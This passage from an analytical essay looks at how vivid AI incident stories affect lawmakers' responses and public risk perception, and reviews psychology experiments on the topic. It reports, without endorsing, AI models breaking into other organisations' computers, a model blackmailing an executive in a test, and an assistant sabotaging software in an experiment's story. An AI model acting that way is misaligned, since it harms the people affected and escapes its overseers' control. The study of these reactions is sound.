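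Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. They named the Hugging Face break-in as an example, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

### The alarm after Coxon's resignation

On 8 September a different kind of story reached Congress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and warned that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Another employee, Samuel Marks, said developers believed their technology could cause human extinction.

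These were forecasts by insiders, so no transcript or test result could settle whether they were right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described such vague warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that ignoring them would be reckless because dozens of people inside the companies sounded increasingly worried and could see models that the public could not.

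Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan special committee. Lieu promoted his kill-switch bill again, while Moran, its co-sponsor, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

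Little happened immediately. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of a wider effort to regulate AI. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, who spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special AI committee, partly because it would save staff from having to learn the subject.

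### The sceptics

Some Republicans had long suspected that AI companies warned about danger for their own benefit. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, later accused Anthropic of self-serving "fear-mongering".

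Amodei replied that Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, only once the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals, but it doesn't address another charge, which 404 Media attributed to many of the industry's critics, that frightening talk makes AI companies look more powerful and valuable.

The suspicion of self-interest returned after Coxon resigned. A commentator for The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called the episode "an op" but thought people should take the concerns seriously anyway. Self-interest doesn't explain Coxon's own actions well, because he gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. It could still explain why a company might welcome the attention.

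Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made a related case from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in *The American Prospect*. They called "mass panic" the worst setting for making policy and asked why Congress did not use existing laws. They suggested that the real reason for talk of a slowdown might be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending their investors' money. They also warned that letting the largest companies coordinate a slowdown, as Amodei proposed, could create a cartel.

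The argument from existing law is stronger for the break-ins than for Coxon's warning. A company that carelessly lets its software enter someone else's computers may be liable whether or not the software is misaligned, and Casar and his colleagues had themselves asked about negligence. But courts usually act after harm has occurred, so existing law does little to address a fear of extinction. The financial argument gives a reason to distrust the remedies the companies prefer, but it can't show that the danger is unreal.

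The White House's position shifted. By May 2026, a powerful new model had led officials who once dismissed AI safety to reconsider, according to Platformer. In August, however, Trump complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", and his administration said very little in public about the break-ins. Republicans in Congress were also divided. Before any developer had disclosed a break-in, Hawley was promoting a bill to track national security risks from AI. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes him calling the bill "pretty modest".

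### Influence or illustration?

A legislator may tell a story because it changed her mind or because it helps win support for a bill she already wanted. Speeches rarely make clear which, but the order of events and the details of a proposal give some clues.

| Proposal | Story that supporters told | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act | The film clip; Alex and Kyle | Krishnamoorthi was already working on the bill a week after Anthropic published the experiment |
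| AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face break-in | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure; Russell had proposed a similar switch in 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's break-ins | Introduced in the week of OpenAI's disclosure and before Anthropic's |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Coxon's warning | Bernie Sanders and Casar announced their plan the week before Coxon resigned |
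| Federal rules for testing AI models | Break-ins at three companies | Blunt Rochester called for them two days after Meta's disclosure |

Coxon cannot have inspired the pause, since Common Dreams reported that Sanders, a Vermont senator, and Casar had already said they would introduce it. The break-ins might have, because Sanders asked the companies in August to stop developing new models. Anthropic's disclosure also cannot explain the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's came early enough to affect the wording, though the sponsors are unlikely to have designed a new government post in a few days. Before Moran introduced his bill with Lieu, he had already warned at the 2025 hearing that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development.

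Members' stated reasons included both a general trend and the facts of a particular case. Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, a trend that the Hugging Face case illustrates. After Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, Trahan said that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called for hearings and progress on the FRONTIER Act. The public knew about the break-ins only because Anthropic had chosen to look for them and publish what it found.

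Blunt Rochester's proposals match the incidents best. She wanted federal standards for testing, requirements for containing models during tests, and a duty to disclose failures. Each addresses something that went wrong or depended on a company's goodwill. A kill switch fits Anthropic's cases less well, because nobody would have known to use it. The first two affected organisations the company reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic did not find the January case until August.

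## What research on other risks predicts a vivid case will do

Legislators who tell a story about AI rarely reveal whether it changed their minds. Psychologists have learned more about how stories affect beliefs about other dangers, such as tornadoes, murder and nuclear accidents, because they can compare those beliefs with records of what happened. Their findings suggest how a vivid AI case might affect someone who hears it. Whether that person overreacts depends on how much a single case can prove.

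### What one reported case can prove

Suppose a laboratory runs a model through a simulated office 3,000 times, then describes one run in which the model threatened a colleague, without mentioning how many other runs went the same way. If each run independently has a probability p of including a threat, the chance of seeing at least one threat in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True rate of threats | Expected number in 3,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
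|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 300 | Over 99.99% |

The threat proves that the behaviour is possible. It also counts against a rate as low as one in a million, because at that rate the laboratory would probably have had nothing to report. But it hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now put the odds at about 51 to 49 in favour of the higher one. A full count would have shown which rate was right, because 3 threats are easy to tell from 300.

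Readers seldom know how many times a laboratory ran a scenario, which further weakens the evidence. The laboratory may also try many scenarios and report only the most striking.

A single case should greatly change the mind of someone who thought the behaviour impossible, but barely affect someone who already accepted that it could happen. A tester who sees no threats in 3,000 runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but can't conclude that it is zero.

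### Examples that come easily to mind

People seldom calculate how common something is. They often judge it by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, showed that this produces predictable errors. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

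In another of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names from memory, recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 less famous ones.

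The boat race and the blackmail test are like the famous names on those lists. Someone judging how often AI systems go wrong will think of them sooner than of the many systems that worked, so the heuristic predicts that failures will seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that seeing an overturned car by the road temporarily makes an accident seem more likely, though they offered this as a common experience, not an experimental result.

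In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told one group that 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People generally guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, so the researchers also compared each estimate with the one they would expect, given this trend, for any cause that common.

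| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.8 times |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 times |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 times |

People in the study thought that floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. Newspaper coverage seemed to explain much of this error. Over 184 days, the local daily reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, even though suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. People still underestimated the number of homicides by more than half. Their estimates were high only relative to the trend across causes of death, a detail that popular summaries of the study tend to omit.

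Later analysis has weakened the evidence for the link with news coverage. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the American data with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three countries, but only the Americans overestimated such deaths relative to less dramatic ones. Combined, the three studies gave moderate evidence that drama made no difference to people's estimates. The deaths people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

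Pachur suggests that people consider where an example came from, and may discount the news when they have a better sample. The analysis compared rankings, so it could have missed subtler distortions, and it does not rule out that news affects how worried people are. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a famous AI story will make people think the risk is more likely.

People have more direct experience of some kinds of AI failure than others. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen many ordinary answers and mistakes, and may give a news story little weight. Hardly anyone has a friend whom an AI system has tried to blackmail, so the news may be their only source of examples. Most people also wouldn't find out if a hiring tool had marked them down. If Pachur is right, stories should most affect beliefs about harms that people cannot observe for themselves.

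### How one story can crowd out others

A vivid case may also change the kind of failure people expect. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems too unusual for past records to help, people imagine a sequence of steps leading to it and judge the event likely if the sequence is convincing. People tend to think of only the simplest sequences, and once they have settled on one, they find it harder to think of others, especially those that end differently.

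Robert Kates's 1962 study of flood plains found that managers seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. People who know only the boat race could similarly treat it as the worst that AI is likely to do. Someone who knows only the blackmail story may watch for scheming machines and overlook a health program with a badly chosen target.

Existing associations can also distort what people learn from a case. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman showed untrained judges drawings and other test material from invented psychiatric patients, along with each patient's diagnosis. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, because people associate suspicion with eyes. Such errors persisted even when the true relationship was the opposite. Films have associated AI with rebellion for decades, so audiences may remember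 an ambiguous case as a rebellion whatever the record shows. None of this research tested beliefs about the causes of technological failures, so it supports the prediction about perceived type only by analogy.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and what an accident signals

People judge a danger by more than how many it kills. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of the difference between hazards. People dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. They regarded hazards as unfamiliar if they were new, hard to observe and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles low. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

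Slovic also argued that people react to what an accident seems to reveal about the future, which he called its signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The train wreck may kill many people but cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because the public understands trains. The reactor accident can cause widespread alarm if people conclude that the experts do not understand the reactor and that worse may follow. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors worldwide.

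Kasperson and colleagues also list events likely to have a high signal value. One is officials resigning "in conscience", from which people may conclude that managers are hiding the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic closely resembles this event. Another is waste spreading beyond a disposal site, from which people may conclude that nobody is in control. The break-ins of 2026 resemble that one. AI is also new and hard to observe, so this research predicts that a minor AI incident will cause more concern than a familiar kind of accident that does more damage.

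Such a reaction can be reasonable. If an incident reveals that engineers did not understand their own system, it is evidence about future incidents. Even a staged test with no victims can provide such evidence. But an inaccurate account can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. People who heard that GPT-4 had thought of hiring a TaskRabbit worker by itself had more reason to worry than the transcript justified.

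The boat race video is funny and easy to remember, so the availability heuristic predicts that people who have seen it will think such failures are more common. But a burning boat in a game inspires little dread, so Slovic's findings predict little worry and little demand for regulation. Both predictions could be right, since a person can think a failure is common but harmless. People might also conclude from the humor that AI failures are trivial, and so lower their estimate of serious harm.

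### How retelling enlarges or shrinks a risk

Most people learn about AI failures from others. Kasperson and colleagues describe the scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends who pass on news of a risk as stations that can strengthen or weaken a signal. They name four features of information that can increase alarm: its volume, disputes over the facts, drama, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. Volume may matter even when the coverage is balanced, because repeated stories keep people's attention on a subject and remind them of earlier failures. Disputes among experts can make people think that nobody really understands the danger, so a public argument over whether a blackmail test was realistic might worry people more than the test did.

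The same process can make a risk seem smaller. The public showed little interest in the dangers of radon gas in homes or of driving without a seat belt, although both were well documented. People could similarly overlook biased software that makes a slightly worse decision about each of thousands of people. Famous events can also take attention from other dangers. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), a study of 20 years of American news about risk, found that the largest events reduced coverage of other risks.

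Alarm can spread from one product to its competitors. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese for bacterial contamination, French cheesemakers expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. By analogy, one company's misbehaving model could damage trust in other companies' models. The cheese case cannot show whether people generalise more readily from a machine's failure than from a person's, which some experiments in the next section address.

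Social amplification is more a framework for organising evidence than a tested theory, and Kasperson and colleagues did not claim that it could predict particular reactions. They relied partly on the link between news coverage and estimates of deaths, which Pachur later found only in the American data. They did not think amplification is always a mistake, because public alarm can draw attention to real harms that a calculation of deaths and injuries leaves out, such as lost trust in institutions.

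Laboratory experiments support one part of the framework. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had people pass balanced information about a topic along a chain, each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative as they travelled, particularly on topics that people dread. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* found that messages gradually lost detail while the sense of danger grew. The tank story changed in much the same way as its warnings dropped out. Someone who hears an AI story fifth-hand will therefore probably know less about it and be more alarmed than the first listener.

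### Stories against statistics

Reviews of the experiments show that stories do not always persuade people more than statistics, contrary to a common belief. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence*, pooled studies of health messages and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, found that statistics were more persuasive when people felt little emotional involvement, and that anecdotes became relatively more persuasive when the threat was severe or personal.

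These results predict that a table of error rates will change more minds than an anecdote when the subject is something like a program that sorts invoices. The anecdote has a better chance of changing minds when the subject is blackmail or human extinction.

Most persuasion experiments measure beliefs straight away, which favours statistics. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, also measured them a day later. For one product, participants received a statistic about how many of its customer reviews were positive, and for another they read about a single customer's experience. They then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Over a day, the average effect on beliefs faded by 73% for statistics but only 32% for stories.

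A story can therefore have a smaller effect than a statistic at first but a larger one a day later. Suppose a statistic lowers someone's trust in a product by 20 points and a story lowers it by 12. A day later, 5.4 points of the statistic's effect and 8.2 points of the story's remain. At these average rates, a story needs about 40% of a statistic's initial effect to match it by the next day.

The 2022 version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* attributes the difference mainly to interference. People mix up percentages because they look alike, whereas a story has distinctive details. Reminders that tied a statistic to its context made it easier to recall. In a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the three economists concluded that unrepresentative stories can produce lasting misperceptions.

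The experiments covered one day and dealt with products, so they cannot show how long the effect of an AI story lasts. Outside the laboratory, standard anecdotes have an extra advantage because each retelling refreshes people's memory of them, while few people repeat the error rates.

### Does a named victim make a difference?

Charities have long believed that donors give more to help one named person than to help thousands. In the best-known evidence for this identifiable victim effect, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that appeals for one sick child raised more than appeals for eight, but only if people saw the child's name, age and photograph. Another famous experiment, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, compared an appeal for a single child with statistics about millions of people. Only the child's appeal had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help,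 so any of these could have caused the difference in donations.

Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, tried to remove these complications. They showed 924 Americans charity appeals about one poor single mother, five mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with the statistics. A second study, with 1,085 people, varied the words and the pictures separately. Neither study found a significant difference between one victim and many. Lee and Feeley's (2016) review, *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, found a very small average effect (a correlation of about 0.05).

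Focusing on a single victim may even be a disadvantage when trying to build support for a policy. Hart and colleagues describe a study by Shanto Iyengar in which participants supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after hearing about one poor person. In an earlier study by Hart, people supported climate policies more after reading about many polar bears than after reading about one. This may be because people are more likely to hold an individual responsible when a story is about that individual.

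Brisha Borden's arrest, which opened ProPublica's article on COMPAS, is the clearest case of this kind among the AI anecdotes. The research gives little reason to expect that her name and photograph made readers think biased scores were more common, since most of these studies measured emotions, donations and support for policies rather than how likely people thought a harm was. It also suggests that ProPublica's figures on thousands of defendants may have built at least as much support for reform as her story did.

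### Why corrections only partly work

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people keep using information after learning it was false. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers still mentioned the paint when they explained the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They relied on the false report less if the correction also gave another cause, such as arson.

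People may keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected because they want a causal explanation and have nothing to replace the discredited one. They may also remember the claim more easily than the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled experiments on this effect in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* and found that corrections usually reduced the influence of false information without removing it.

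This research suggests that correcting a distorted AI story works better when the correction gives people a new account to remember. "The testers told GPT-4 to hire someone, and it made up the lie" should therefore work better than "the TaskRabbit story is misleading." Branwen's account of how the tank legend arose has the same advantage over calling the story false.

Two other remedies look weaker. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort estimates of deaths and asked them to avoid the error, but the students' estimates were no more accurate. Jagiello and Hills had people pass information from one to the next, and showing some of them the original balanced information again did not reduce the bias. Sending readers back to a system card may therefore help less than one would hope.

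Correcting a story is harder still when it is accurate but unusual, because it contains no false statement to retract. The audience is missing the number of runs in which nothing happened, and statistics are the kind of information people forget fastest.

### Predictions for AI

Applied to AI, these findings give six predictions. They are analogies from other subjects, and some are better supported than others.

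1. **Likelihood.** A vivid case will raise people's estimates of how likely AI harm is, mainly for harms they cannot observe in their own lives. Pachur's results suggest that the effect may be small or absent when people have experience to draw on.
2. **Worry.** Blackmail and break-ins will cause more worry than the boat race, even among people who remember all of them equally well. A comic case may make failures seem more common without making them seem more serious.
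3. **Type.** People will expect the next failure to resemble the case they know, and will find other causes harder to imagine. Two stories could therefore produce the same level of concern and support for different remedies.
4. **Generalisation.** A failure by one company's system will reduce trust in other companies' systems, especially if it suggests that developers do not understand what they have built.
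5. **Persistence.** The effect of a story will outlast that of a statistic presented at the same time. An article that gives both a striking case and a reassuring rate may leave readers balanced on the first day and alarmed on the second.
6. **Correction.** A correction will reduce the effect of a distorted story but not eliminate it, and will work better if it explains what actually happened. General warnings about vivid stories will do little.

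## Experiments on how AI stories change people's judgement of risk

The six predictions come from research on other dangers, such as tornadoes, reactor accidents and contaminated cheese. Since 2022, researchers have published experiments that test some of them for AI. In most of these experiments, people recruited through a paid survey website read one of several short texts and then answer questions. The texts are assigned at random, so if the groups answer differently, the text is the likely cause. Participants usually answer within minutes of reading and, unlike most news readers, are paid to read carefully.

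### From one failed system to others

Algorithmic transference is people's tendency to generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise from one person's failure to other people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) named this effect in *Algorithmic Transference* and tested it in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. Several experiments used two versions of a story adapted from a real news report. In one, an algorithm used by the state of Arkansas cut the home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. In the other, a person made the cut. Readers then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or another person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

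The table gives the average ratings from this experiment and three others. A higher number means that readers thought another failure more likely.

| Failure in the story | Readers | Algorithm failed | Person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care in Arkansas | 205 from a survey website | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Welfare payments in Britain | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
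| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502, told how often such calculations are wrong | 5.44 | 4.77 |

Knowing more about AI did not make people less prone to this. The technology specialists showed the same gap as everyone else, and in the experiment with 502 people, scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference.

Longoni and colleagues think the cause is a belief that algorithms are all alike. On a 7-point scale of similarity, people rated algorithms 5.60 and human officials 4.46. This difference accounted statistically for most of the gap in expected failures. In an experiment with 403 people, the researchers tried to change the belief by telling some readers that states rely on different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person was 0.89 points without this note and 0.19 with it, which is too small to distinguish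 from chance.

Human oversight had a similar effect. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, readers expected no more errors than from a person working alone. Readers were also asked how willing they would be to apply for disability benefits in their own state. Without such oversight, those who had read about an algorithm's mistakes and would be dealing with another algorithm were less willing than those who had read about a human official's mistakes and would be dealing with another official.

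Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the ratings cannot show how much the story itself raised expectations. Some readers may have distrusted algorithms from the start. Longoni and colleagues reply that general distrust would not have disappeared when they described the algorithms as varied. This is reasonable, but their note said outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so they came close to telling readers what to think. In a further experiment with 400 people, the gap appeared only among those who were at least moderately uncomfortable with new technology, so distrust seems to play some part. The human versions of the stories are also sometimes hard to believe. In the British one, a single person miscalculates welfare payments for people across the country, which readers might dismiss as a freak event.

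Generalising from one AI system to others is also sometimes reasonable. The blackmail study found similar behaviour in models from several companies, while benefits programs built by different contractors may share little. Someone who hears that one chatbot blackmailed an executive in a test has better grounds for wondering whether other chatbots would do the same than a reader in Kentucky has for distrusting that state's benefits program because of the Arkansas algorithm.

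### A double standard for misconduct

The benefits algorithms made mistakes, whereas many of the best-known AI stories are about systems that seem to do wrong on purpose. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied that kind of story and included a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing.

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs harmful software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Colleagues cannot do their work, and managers scold them. In the other, the assistant follows the rules and installs ordinary software. Readers then rated how likely chatbot assistants (or human assistants) in general were to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law after someone in authority had told them not to.

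The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and called it either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". This time the readers rated humans in general and AIs in general. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the group the assistant belonged to.

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
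| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, people generalised from both the chatbot and the human, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In the second, one AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general, but they did not generalise in this way from one human's sabotage.

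Manoli and colleagues suggest that people generalise when a group seems uniform. Personal assistants are a narrow group, so people may judge the others by one bad assistant. People know that humans vary, but few have enough experience of AI systems to tell them apart. This explanation fits what Longoni and colleagues found about benefits algorithms. But Manoli and colleagues did not measure how uniform the groups seemed, and they changed three things between experiments: they gave the assistant a name, broadened the group, and had readers rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could explain why the results differ.

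The "double standard" refers to how much one case changed people's opinions, not which group they thought was worse. People who read about the AI's sabotage still rated AIs in general as less likely to do wrong (3.61) than people who read about a human's sabotage rated humans (4.15).

These two experiments are also the clearest evidence that reading about a single case can make people think AI misconduct is more likely, because the comparison groups read almost the same story without the misconduct. However, the story was invented and presented the assistant's motive as fact, while the records of most real cases don't establish the motive.

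### Mistakes that no person would make

The boat is funny partly because no human player would circle in flames while the race went on. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied how people react to mistakes like this and argue that people judge an AI as they would judge a person.

An example with invented numbers shows why that can mislead. Suppose a job applicant is equally likely to be good or bad at mathematics. Good applicants fail an easy question 2% of the time and bad ones 20%, so an applicant who fails it has a 91% chance of being bad at mathematics. On a hard question, good applicants fail 50% of the time and bad ones 90%, so a failure raises that chance only to 64%, and an employer is right to worry more about a failure on the easy question.

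If an AI's failures are unrelated to how hard people find a question, a good system might fail 18% of both easy and hard questions, and a poor one 40%. A failure on either kind then raises the probability that the system is poor to 69%. An employer who reacts more strongly to a failure on an easy question is applying a rule that works only for people.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5, an older version of ChatGPT, on 414 school mathematics questions. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a question. But the 911 participants who had to predict its answers expected it to do worse on questions that are hard for humans. When they learned that it had failed a question, they lowered their expectations more if the question was easy.

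Dreyfuss and Raux then studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on a website. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Every answer was useless, but some were more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the less reasonable answers lost more trust in the chatbot than those who saw the more reasonable ones, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the second group. Only 1.3% of the first group went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second, but those percentages represent only about six and 15 people.

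A comic failure may therefore damage an AI system's reputation for competence more than an equally serious but dull one. The experiments measured trust and expected performance, but not whether people thought the systems were dangerous. Someone who decides from the boat video that AI is stupid may use it less and also fear it less, which was Branwen's complaint about the tank legend.

Later evidence is less clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid small sums for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each new diagram was worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded, so a higher bid meant more confidence in the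 tool.

More failures lowered bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On a separate questionnaire, however, people's opinion of how useful AI was to them fell somewhat more after the easy failures.

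The experiment's setup may explain part of the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux. Everyone who bid had seen all ten attempts and a summary of how many had failed, which readers of an anecdote almost never get. People may pay less attention to how silly a failure looks once they know how often failures happen, though neither study tested this.

### Victims, arguments and the level of concern

In an experiment on AI risks, researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes (convincing fake pictures or recordings of real people), harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that described the scale of the problem in statistics. People were more concerned after reading every story than before, and the versions about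 a victim increased concern significantly more. This suggests that a named victim can make people think a danger greater, which research on charity appeals had given little reason to expect.

Readers also found the victim stories more vivid, and this statistically accounted for their greater effect. That may help reconcile the result with the charity research. If vividness causes the effect, a single victim matters only when the story makes the victim easy to imagine, and a vivid story about a group might have as much effect. The researchers did not vary vividness separately, however, so this explanation is only plausible. They also measured concern, which can rise because a harm seems worse, even if it seems no more likely.

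The most effective story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. The other stories drew on news reports, but this one was set in an imagined future. Its effect shows that a story can raise concern without being true, at least during an experiment.

Arguments can raise concern too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly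 permanent and severe.

Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, while the median rose from 50% to 70%. The median rose more because the survey recorded only ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. Enough people moved from below 60% to above it that the middle person's answer shifted from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

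How much people already knew made a clear difference:

| Earlier acquaintance with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The small average fall among the experts comes from just two people, so it means little. The pattern among the others is more informative. It fits the expectation that a single case should change newcomers' views most, because it makes up a larger share of the evidence they have seen.

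The survey is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. There was no comparison group, so some people may have changed their estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, although they answered anonymously. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study.

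### Do catastrophe stories distract from present harms?

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. For the standard anecdotes, the worry is that someone who hears about AI blackmail will stop caring about harms from hiring tools and benefits programs. The third prediction, that a vivid case makes other causes of failure harder to imagine, implies something similar.

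Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

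The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which are small changes of about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, and there the evidence for an increase was weak.

If catastrophe stories were a distraction, ratings of present harms should have fallen. For the most part they did not:

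| Rating of present harms after catastrophe headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

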